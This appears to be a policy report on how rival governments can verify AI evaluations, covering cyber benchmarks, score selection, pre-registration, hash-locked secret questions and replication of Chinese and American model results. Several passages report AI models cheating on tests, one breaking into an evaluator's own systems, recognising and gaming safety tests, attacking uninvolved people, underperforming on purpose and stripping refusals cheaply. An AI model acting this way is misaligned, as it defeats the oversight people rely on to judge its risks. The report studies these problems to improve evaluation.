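The name "Kimi K3" can also refer to different systems. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, August 2026) compared two set-ups. One ran on Moonshot's own service, with step-by-step reasoning and a filter. The other ran the official weights on another company's servers, with neither. A foreign official who read that "Kimi K3" had passed a test would need to know which set-up the evaluator had used. Scores can also change when the model stays the same. CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.2, two weeks before the joint one, gave the model 21% on what appears to be the same V8 benchmark, three points lower than its score in the joint assessment.

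**Effort and budget.** UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, acknowledges that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because the testers did not tune their methods to them. The study used 70 of the institute's 96 short hacking tasks, to compare results with earlier years, and allowed five attempts at each. To check whether these limits mattered, the testers ran all 96 tasks with twenty times the computing budget, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

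Two models given the same computing budget can cost very different amounts to run. The institute estimated that one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal with $85 could make one attempt with Opus or 71 with DeepSeek. If each DeepSeek attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts would be about even. An evaluator who gives every model ten attempts measures skill fairly but can understate the danger of a cheap model.

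Switching off the American models' safeguards was sensible for comparing ability, but it makes the American lead look larger than it is for users of the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An official who wants to know which model a criminal could use most easily needs a comparison with all safeguards on, and Kimi K3 might well be the more dangerous model under those conditions.

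Even that comparison has limited meaning for open-weight models. According to a congressional report described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Z.ai's newest open-weight model at first refused roughly 95% of requests, but someone could reduce that to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

**Scoring.** The same ExploitBench results support both "Kimi K3 earns a third of the points" and "Kimi K3 fails every time" as headlines. The network test's score can also mislead because its steps are unequal. The later ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explains, so an average of 17 steps out of 32 is probably less than half of the work. On the other hand, the simulated network had no defenders and a deliberate way in, so finishing the attack there is easier than against a well-run company.

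Cheating by the tested model also makes results harder to score. UK AISI found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests, and it treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may miss cases. On one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's own test systems. Strict scoring would count this as a failure, though it suggests that the model would be dangerous if misused.

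Moonshot's launch figures present Kimi K3 far more favourably than the poor cyber results do, though both can be accurate. Across the 35 benchmarks the company chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even a single gap can sound large or small depending on how it is expressed. UK AISI's study reported that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, which sounds much closer than a score of 24% against 76%.

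### What zero out of 41 means

A model that can sometimes build a complete attack on V8 could still fail all 41 tasks, as Kimi K3 did. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it fails 41 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^41, which equals 5% when *p* is about 7%. Zero successes in 41 tasks therefore rules out success rates above about 7% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

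Benchmark tasks are not independent tries. All 41 flaws are in one program, so the attacks probably share techniques. A model that lacks one of these techniques may fail on every task, and a better tool or a hint could turn many failures into successes at once. Statisticians can allow for this with an effective number of tries, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes. With a correlation of 0.1, the 41 tasks are equivalent to about eight independent tries, and zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate as high as roughly 30%. A real attacker can also look for the easiest flaw, so an average over 41 flaws may not be the relevant figure.

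A score of zero can also go out of date quickly. Willison (2026) quotes results from a test by Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, on 100 tasks from an internal hacking benchmark. GLM-5.2 never took full control of a target program. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released two months later, did so in 4% of trials, and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. A model with a 4% success rate would still score zero in 41 independent tries about 19% of the time, so a test of ExploitBench's size could miss an improvement like this.

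### Picking the best of several runs

Random error turns into bias when someone chooses which result to publish. Suppose an evaluator runs ten equally good tests of one model, each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. The average of the ten would typically be off by only about 1 point. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest result would overstate the true score by about 4.6 points on average (1.54 standard deviations), and the lowest would understate it by the same amount. The highest of two results would overstate it by an average of 1.7 points, and the highest of 27 by about 6.

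An evaluator that wanted a domestic model to seem harmless could publish only the model's lowest hacking score, and every number in the report would still be genuine.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed that this kind of selection was possible on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking the public to choose between two anonymous answers. The site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they measured the effect by submitting models themselves. Two identical copies of one small model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of that size can be expected by chance, but a company that published only the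 higher score would have gained four places. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Many of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their experiment with identical copies is still persuasive, because the gap between the copies' scores cannot reflect a difference in quality. When the versions differ, part of the gap may be real, and a developer has good reason to release the better one. The published score will still tend to be too high, because luck helped to select it. Testing the chosen version again and reporting only the new score would remove that bias. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a company can test. A state evaluator could follow the first rule by reporting all its runs, including any it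 considers botched.

### Committing to a plan before the test

Pre-registration reduces an evaluator's freedom to make choices about a test after seeing the results. Before testing, the evaluator writes down which models, tasks and settings it will use, what it will exclude and what score would count as worrying. It then deposits the plan somewhere that records the date.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an unusually strict preregistration. On 25 March 2026 the researchers fixed their data, eleven test configurations and exclusion rules, and later applied them to six models that had not existed when they registered the plan. They therefore could not have tried different analyses on those models and kept the one they liked. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) adds a hash commitment, a short code computed from the plan that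 would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Its team also kept a dated log of every later change, which matters because plans often have to change. If UK AISI and CAISI had registered a plan for Kimi K3, readers could have seen which tests the hosting problem had forced them to drop.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers at a minimum to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered these criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that evaluators register the rate of harmful behaviour that their test could detect. An evaluator needs 299 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of behaviour that occurs in 1% of trials. If the registered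 plan called for only fifty, a foreign reader would know in advance that a clean result would mean little.

An evaluator that wants a particular answer can still register a weak test, with poor tools and few attempts, and follow the plan exactly. It can also rehearse in private and register the design that gave the best results. The researchers who registered their plan in March had openly tested fourteen earlier models first, but a less scrupulous team could hide such a rehearsal. If the register is not public, an evaluator could also register several plans and reveal only one. Pre-registration cannot force a government to publish a result it dislikes, although a rival would at least know that something was missing if a registered plan had no report.

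### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can skew a result even if the evaluator makes every choice well, and it affects models from both countries. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to levels approaching those of American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (The Next Web) gives scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%.

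Models may notice a test far more often than they mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who searched only for such remarks would miss most cases. Anthropic has since used tools that read a model's internal activity, and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. These percentages come from different methods, so they can't be used to rank Chinese and American models.

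Knowing how often a model recognises a test is less useful than knowing how its behaviour changes when it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 give neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Other evidence suggests that it can go either way:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and its author calls it very tentative.
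- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite in six models at OpenAI. The models handled warnings and restrictions less well in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling them that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially. A correct description and a false one had opposite effects.
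- Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined a cyber test at UK AISI in which the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reconstructions, it often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a model's failure on a safety test as important evidence even if the model knew the situation was artificial, as a developer may claim when its model fails a rival's test. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves more doubt, because the suspicion may explain it.

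A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), UK AISI found in December 2025 that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but found no evidence yet that they tried it spontaneously.

### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

Some behaviour appears only in response to a particular word or topic. The House committees' November 2026 warning about hidden behaviour in Chinese models has a political source. Two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released the report (Select Committee on the CCP, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They drew partly on classified briefings (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026), which outsiders cannot check.

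Some of the evidence can be checked, however. Bot Mutiny notes that the report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. If that is right, it is a security problem whatever the chairmen's motives. It would not show that anyone planned the flaw, because training a model to avoid certain topics might also make it worse at other tasks.

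An ordinary coding test would probably miss the effect because its prompts rarely mention politics. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. If testers can guess the trigger, they can run a more reliable test by giving the model the same coding task many times, with and without the sensitive phrase, and comparing the number of security flaws. Any laboratory can do this when the model's weights are open, and the method would work equally well on an American model.

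## Secret test questions and results that others can check

To repeat a rival's test, a laboratory needs the rival's questions, and evaluators have good reason to keep them secret. Once questions are online, developers' web crawlers collect them and a model can learn the answers in training, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident and is hard to detect. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, point out that the usual checks look for matching strings of words, so a rephrased question can get past them. A model able to solve 44% of the tasks in a test would score about 63% if it had memorised the answers to a random third of the test.

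Training on the test questions makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of hacking ability. It also makes safeguards look stronger than they are, because a developer can train the model to refuse the published attack prompts and leave it vulnerable to others. Biology and chemistry questions are dangerous to publish because a good set also serves as a list of the steps that amateurs get wrong.

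When a test is secret, a foreign reader can't tell whether the answer key was right or whether companies in the evaluator's country had already seen the questions.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, partly on secret questions. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own figures as showing that the model was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

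DeepSeek itself claimed less than that. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the model with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concedes that Gemini has more world knowledge. Willison quotes DeepSeek's conclusion that V4 Pro "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes the same admission. The two sides' conclusions were therefore closer than "two months against eight" suggests.

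CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, and counts two of them as held out:

| Benchmark | Task | Held out | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | No | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting tools in another programming language | Yes | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
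| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | No | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | Yes | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | No | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | No | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | No | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

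CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated its full score from those results. Technical problems spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2.

Either side could support its case from this table, because how far DeepSeek was behind Opus 4.6 depends on how much weight each row gets. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond. It lost by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

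### How CAISI turned the scores into months

CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of the former and the difficulty of the latter together. If model *i* has ability θ*ᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty δ*ⱼ*, the chance that the model solves the task is

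*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. Because the method estimates difficulty separately, it can put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. CAISI's chart of the lag uses 16 benchmarks and 35 models, while the table includes only nine benchmarks.

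CAISI then rescaled the ability scores so that every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, the equation gives Opus 4.6 a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. The lag is the time since American models were at DeepSeek's current score.

DeepSeek's score has a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, American models gained about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress. That random error is too small to explain the dispute.

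The choice of tasks matters much more, because the equation gives each model a single ability value for all tasks. DeepSeek tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but solved less than half as many hacking challenges. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight and divided each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. On the nine benchmarks in the table, hacking and ARC-AGI-2 therefore count for 20% each and PortBench for 10%, so the three tests where DeepSeek did worst make up half the total. The three mathematics contests together count for 20%.

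Florian Brand made much the same complaint in Brand and Lambert (2026), *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, part of a newsletter he writes with Nathan Lambert. He attributes the size of the gap to those three benchmarks. He also cites an index by the research group Epoch AI, which applies item response theory to a different set of tests and has shown a gap of roughly three to seven months since early 2025. According to the newsletter, Lambert disagrees with him and thinks closed models are further ahead. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) had already objected to treating the gap as a single distance, because that hides which abilities the open models have caught up on.

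The equation also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests this assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejects it on all of them. Within each benchmark, some tasks separated models about ten times as sharply as others. A fuller equation, *p* = σ[*a*(θ − δ)], gives each task its own sharpness, *a*, but estimating *a* takes more data. CAISI chose the equation without *a* for its simplicity and predictive performance. Thirty-five models are also very few compared with the thousands of people who take a typical human exam. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that the faster estimation methods could rank models unreliably when the set was small or unevenly spread. GPT-5.5 still ranks above DeepSeek,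 because it wins or ties on every benchmark, but the "eight months" figure is less precise than its margin of error implies.

### Leaked answers or slanted questions

An American official might read the table as evidence that DeepSeek trained its model to pass public tests, and that its scores on the secret tests show its true level. A Chinese official might reply that an American agency wrote the secret tests and that they suit American models.

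A comparison with GPT-5.4 mini helps to test both explanations. CAISI needed a comparable American model for a study of running costs, and GPT-5.4 mini was the only one left after it excluded those that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. DeepSeek should have scored lower than GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench if contamination had inflated its public scores more, or if PortBench favoured American models. It scored 44%, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 41%. This counts against the idea that DeepSeek's profile is unique to Chinese models, or that PortBench penalises Chinese models as such. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models on one secret benchmark, and both developers may have trained towards public tests to a similar degree.

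The hacking scores also fit poorly with contamination as the main cause. CAISI built the hacking benchmark from existing challenges on an Arizona State University platform and does not count it as held out, yet DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 on it by 39 points, more than on either secret test. A simpler explanation is that several public tests have become too easy to separate the best models. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores were only six points apart (90% and 96%), but DeepSeek made two and a half times as many mistakes.

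The secret questions may also be better hidden from DeepSeek than from American developers. CAISI ran DeepSeek on rented hardware with weights that anyone can download, so DeepSeek had no reason to receive the questions. Closed American models normally run on their developers' computers, which must receive each question to answer it. Companies can promise not to keep records of the questions, but CAISI's report describes no such arrangement for PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation, which wrote the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, calls them "semi-private" because a limited number of outsiders may have seen them, and Chinese officials could fairly ask who those outsiders were.

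As one precaution against charges of bias, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, which Handy AI's *Model Drop* gives as 90.1%. The match makes it unlikely that CAISI made a serious mistake in running the model. But GPQA consists of science questions with short answers, so the match is little help in judging the software that let the model act as an agent in the hacking and programming tests. Brand objects that this software was a simple loop with access to a command line, whereas developers train their models to work in richer tools such as Claude Code. Poor software could lower every model's score, and Brand gives no evidence that it lowered DeepSeek's more than others'.

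CAISI also says it fixed its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. If so, it could not have dropped tests that DeepSeek unexpectedly passed. But it could still have chosen a suite that put DeepSeek at a disadvantage, because its September 2025 evaluation had already found DeepSeek weakest in software engineering and cyber tasks. Even with the suite fixed, CAISI grouped some benchmarks by their results in one of the 2026 charts, which sets the benchmarks DeepSeek chose beside those where CAISI says the model lags. Foreign readers must also take CAISI's word for when it fixed the suite, though CAISI could have proved the date without revealing any questions.

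### Locking questions in advance

A hash commitment, which researchers also use to lock test plans, provides that proof. With a standard hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. An evaluator would use it as follows:

1. It finishes the questions, answer key and scoring rules, and adds a long random string, called a salt, to each question file.
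2. It computes a code for each file and publishes the codes where others can confirm the date.
3. It runs the test and publishes the scores.
4. Later it shows a question and its salt to the public, or to a rival's experts in confidence.
5. They recompute the code and compare it with the published one.

The salt stops outsiders from confirming guesses about which questions are in the test. Without it, a rival could hash a suspected question and look for a match.

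Matching codes prove only that the question existed in that form on that date, not that the evaluator used it, that the answer was right, or that no favoured company got a copy. To show which questions were used, *TRUCE* (2024) proposes cryptographic proofs or secure hardware, so that auditors and model owners know they are dealing with the same ones. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) calls results on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum", even when the proof is sound. A series of results from one locked benchmark is more useful, because readers can at least see whether newer models improve on it.

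Evaluators can lock grades in the same way. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes that an AI judge publish the hash of each score before it is told which model wrote the answer. In a pilot with 58 questions, some judges changed their scores once they were told. For example, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 raised its scores for an Indian model's answers on the chip war by 7 points. The pilot made dozens of such comparisons, so a few would look significant by chance, and the changes did not consistently follow national lines. But blind grading takes little extra work, and a locked score lets a suspicious government confirm that the grading was blind, provided the judge couldn't recognise the model by its style.

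### Releasing questions, or a random sample of them

Once an evaluator retires a benchmark, it can publish everything and let readers check it against the codes. Publication comes too late for an official deciding about a new model this month, but over several rounds a rival would learn whether the evaluator's secret tests were generally sound. The evaluator has to write replacements, but it can limit that work by retiring a third of the questions each year. Item response models can keep old and new results comparable if the tests share enough questions.

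It can also publish a table of which model solved which numbered task, without the question text. CAISI's report gives only totals for each benchmark. With the full table, Chinese researchers could refit the equation, change the weights or leave out PortBench. They could also look for bad questions without reading them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that if the simple equation holds, models that pass one task should be more likely to pass any other. If strong models fail a task that weak ones pass, its answer key may well be wrong.

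Someone has to read the questions to judge whether they are relevant, but a sample may be enough. An evaluator that chooses its own sample will be tempted to show its best work. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol, NoCherry, to prevent this. The evaluator registers a separate code for every question with several independent servers, which never see the questions that stay secret. A random number from a public network, which publishes a new one every three seconds, then determines the sample. The evaluator must use a number generated after it registered the codes, so it cannot arrange the draw. Anyone can check that it revealed the right questions, and a missing one counts as a failure.

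A random sample will usually expose widespread faults but will often miss rare ones. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a 10% sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one bad question if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is one. For a benchmark with 285 tasks, like CAISI's hacking test, revealing about 28 would give an 88% chance of finding at least one of twenty faulty tasks. The evaluator would then have to replace the 28 it had revealed.

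An evaluator could try to cheat by registering the same questions several times and revealing only the most favorable sample. Suppose ten of 1,000 questions are bad and each draw samples 10% of them all. A single draw misses all ten bad questions about 35% of the time, but an evaluator that secretly makes five draws has an 88% chance of getting at least one that misses them all. NoCherry therefore requires the evaluator and its readers to agree in advance on a name for the audit and on the servers whose signatures count. Each honest server accepts only one registration under that name.

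The protection holds if just one required server is honest, so each government could insist on running one of the servers and would not need to trust the others. But a server can spoil an audit by failing to sign, so a hostile government could block its rival's audit and blame the network. Random sampling also cannot reveal what the evaluator left out, because if a cyber test omits a whole kind of attack, every sample from it will too.

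### Questions from both sides

For dangerous subjects, even a small sample may give too much away. *Hashmarks* (2023) describes a way to publish test questions while hiding the answers. Experts each write questions and hash the correct answers. A coordinator sends every expert the others' questions without the answers, and uses their replies to filter the collection. Anyone can test a model on the published questions by hashing its reply and comparing it with the published hash, but someone who doesn't know the answer learns only the question.

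The scheme works for answers with one exact form, such as a number or the name of a compound, but not for a laboratory plan. Computers can also guess short answers, so the scheme uses a deliberately slow hash function. The cross-checking could be its most useful part for rival states. If Chinese and American experts independently gave the same answer to a question, neither government could easily dismiss it as the other's mistake.

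Questions from both sides would also let the two governments measure home advantage. Suppose evaluators in countries A and B each write half of a test. A's model solves 70% of A's questions and 60% of B's, while B's model solves 50% of A's and 55% of B's. A's model therefore leads by 20 points on A's half and by 5 on B's. If both sides slant their questions equally, its real lead is the average, 12.5 points, and the home advantage is 7.5 points. The calculation doesn't show whether that advantage comes from leaked questions or from an honest disagreement about which skills matter. Readers would still have learned more about DeepSeek V4 Pro from such a test than they could from PortBench, because only one side wrote PortBench.

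### Who keeps the questions

The two governments could give the questions to a third party instead of trusting each other. But a third party can have undisclosed ties to a company whose models it tests, as a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 and kept most of its problems unpublished. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of about 25%. Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time that day. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the support.

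Epoch AI then set out its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised on the forum and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Besiroglu also mentioned a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing that set and could not vouch for o3's score until it had used the set. The economist Paul Romer quoted Glazer in *A Harsh Lesson About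 the World of Tech* and wrote of the benchmark's "collapse".

OpenAI could have gained from its access to FrontierMath without training on the problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that the main benefit was the ability to validate models on the benchmark. A developer who can run a test at will can compare many versions of a model and keep whatever raises the score.

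Later results do not show that OpenAI benefited. On the hardest group of problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it could not, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In the larger, easier group, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the others, a difference that Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes as statistically insignificant. But because the smaller set has only 53 problems, a gap would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. The hidden problems in the hardest group may also be easier, which could mask an advantage. Epoch could test this by giving both sets to a model from a company that had seen neither.

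A state that pays for a test of its own national champions is in much the same position as OpenAI was. Epoch AI has since adopted a better rule. On its *FrontierMath* page for a newer collection of unsolved problems, it promises to grant access to its answer-checking programs "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". Two rival governments could go further by splitting the cost equally and agreeing that neither receives the answers. They would also need to publish those terms before anyone writes a question, because secrecy about funding did much of the damage to Epoch.

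Keeping test questions secure does not ensure that they are free of errors. Epoch AI had mathematicians review every FrontierMath problem, and it says a second review of a random sample found errors in only about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch released a corrected version in June. It had fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

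If Epoch had opened twelve of the old problems at random, the chance of all twelve being sound would have been about 0.1%. But reviewers still have to recognise the faulty problems, and Epoch's first reviewers missed most of them. A government that receives a sample of its rival's questions should have its own experts check them, with the best AI help available.

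## Repeating developers' published results on the other side

Rival governments can check some claims without first agreeing on who writes the test questions or keeps them secret. Developers publish scores on well-known tests with nearly every new model, and evaluators in another country can try to reproduce those scores. These attempts have shown how much honest testers' results can differ, which a government should know before it accuses a rival of lying.

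### What people mean by replication

A rerun puts the same questions to the same model with the same settings. It can expose an invented score, a mislabelled model version or a lucky run, but it can't show that the questions were any good. Even an honest rerun will rarely match the published result exactly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes two runs of one safety test, with settings that should have removed randomness. In one run, four models gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe answers out of 200. In the other, the models ranked in a different order. At most one answer in a hundred was identical in both runs, probably because tiny rounding differences changed one word of an answer, which then changed everything after it.

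Evaluators can also test the same claim on new tasks, as CAISI did when it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on secret questions. If their results differ from the developer's, the cause could be leaked answers to the original tasks or differences between the two sets of tasks.

In a reanalysis, a rival's experts can check the original records (the model's saved answers, the grades and the logs) for wrong grades, dropped cases and attempts that ran out of time. They can do this even for a model they will never get access to, but they would have to trust that the records are genuine and complete.

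Grading the same answers by a different method can greatly change a result. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected answers from 13 open models to the prompts of five safety benchmarks, then graded every answer by all five benchmarks' methods. On one benchmark's prompts, its own method classed about 97% of the answers as unsafe because it counted almost any answer. Another benchmark's method, which required specific harmful details, classed 12% of the same answers as unsafe.

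### When two scores disagree

Governments need a rule for deciding when a gap between two scores calls for an explanation. The usual one divides the gap by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores as fractions, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of independent tasks behind them. Chance alone has less than a 5% probability of producing a gap of more than two standard errors. Suppose a developer reports 81% and a rival's evaluator gets 74%. With 200 tasks per score, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. With 500 tasks per score, it is about 2.7, and someone should look for a cause.

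Even if chance could explain the gap between two scores, that doesn't show that they agree. With 200 tasks, the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −1 to 15 points. If two governments decided in advance that differences under five points don't matter, they could declare agreement only when the whole interval fell within five points of zero in either direction. With scores near 80%, that takes about 500 tasks per score even if the two results are identical. Many benchmarks are smaller, so the comparison will often be inconclusive.

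The formula also assumes that each score comes from a separate sample of questions. In a rerun, both sides use the same questions, so neither can have drawn an easier set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar new ones, and accuracy on the fixed set has a smaller margin of error.

If the two sides exchange results task by task, they can use a more sensitive test. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the developer's run solved and *c* the number that only the rerun solved. Then *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*). On 200 shared tasks, the difference between 81% and 74% is 14 tasks. If *b* is 14 and *c* is 0, *z* is 3.7 and something systematic went wrong. If *b* is 40 and *c* is 26, *z* is 1.7, which is ordinary noise.

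### Kimi K2 Thinking: 71% or 56%

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. The company's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a score of 71.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of about 500 real software problems. CAISI got 56.2% on the same benchmark. The gap is about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

The most likely cause is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Moonshot adapted its scaffold from a public one called SWE-agent, rewrote the instructions to suit the tasks and averaged five runs. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score on this test by up to 15 points, and GPT-5's by up to 11. In Epoch's chart, the two models' scores range from about 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Moonshot's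 and CAISI's figures both fall within that range, so they could differ without either organization having misreported its result.

CAISI has since noted, in its GLM-5.2 report, that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and computing budget. CAISI's 56% should therefore be compared with its own scores for GPT-5 (63.0%), Opus 4 (66.7%) and DeepSeek V3.1 (54.8%) rather than with a score that an American company reported for itself. Even this comparison may not be quite fair. Epoch finds that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, so Kimi K2 Thinking might have come closer to GPT-5 with a better scaffold.

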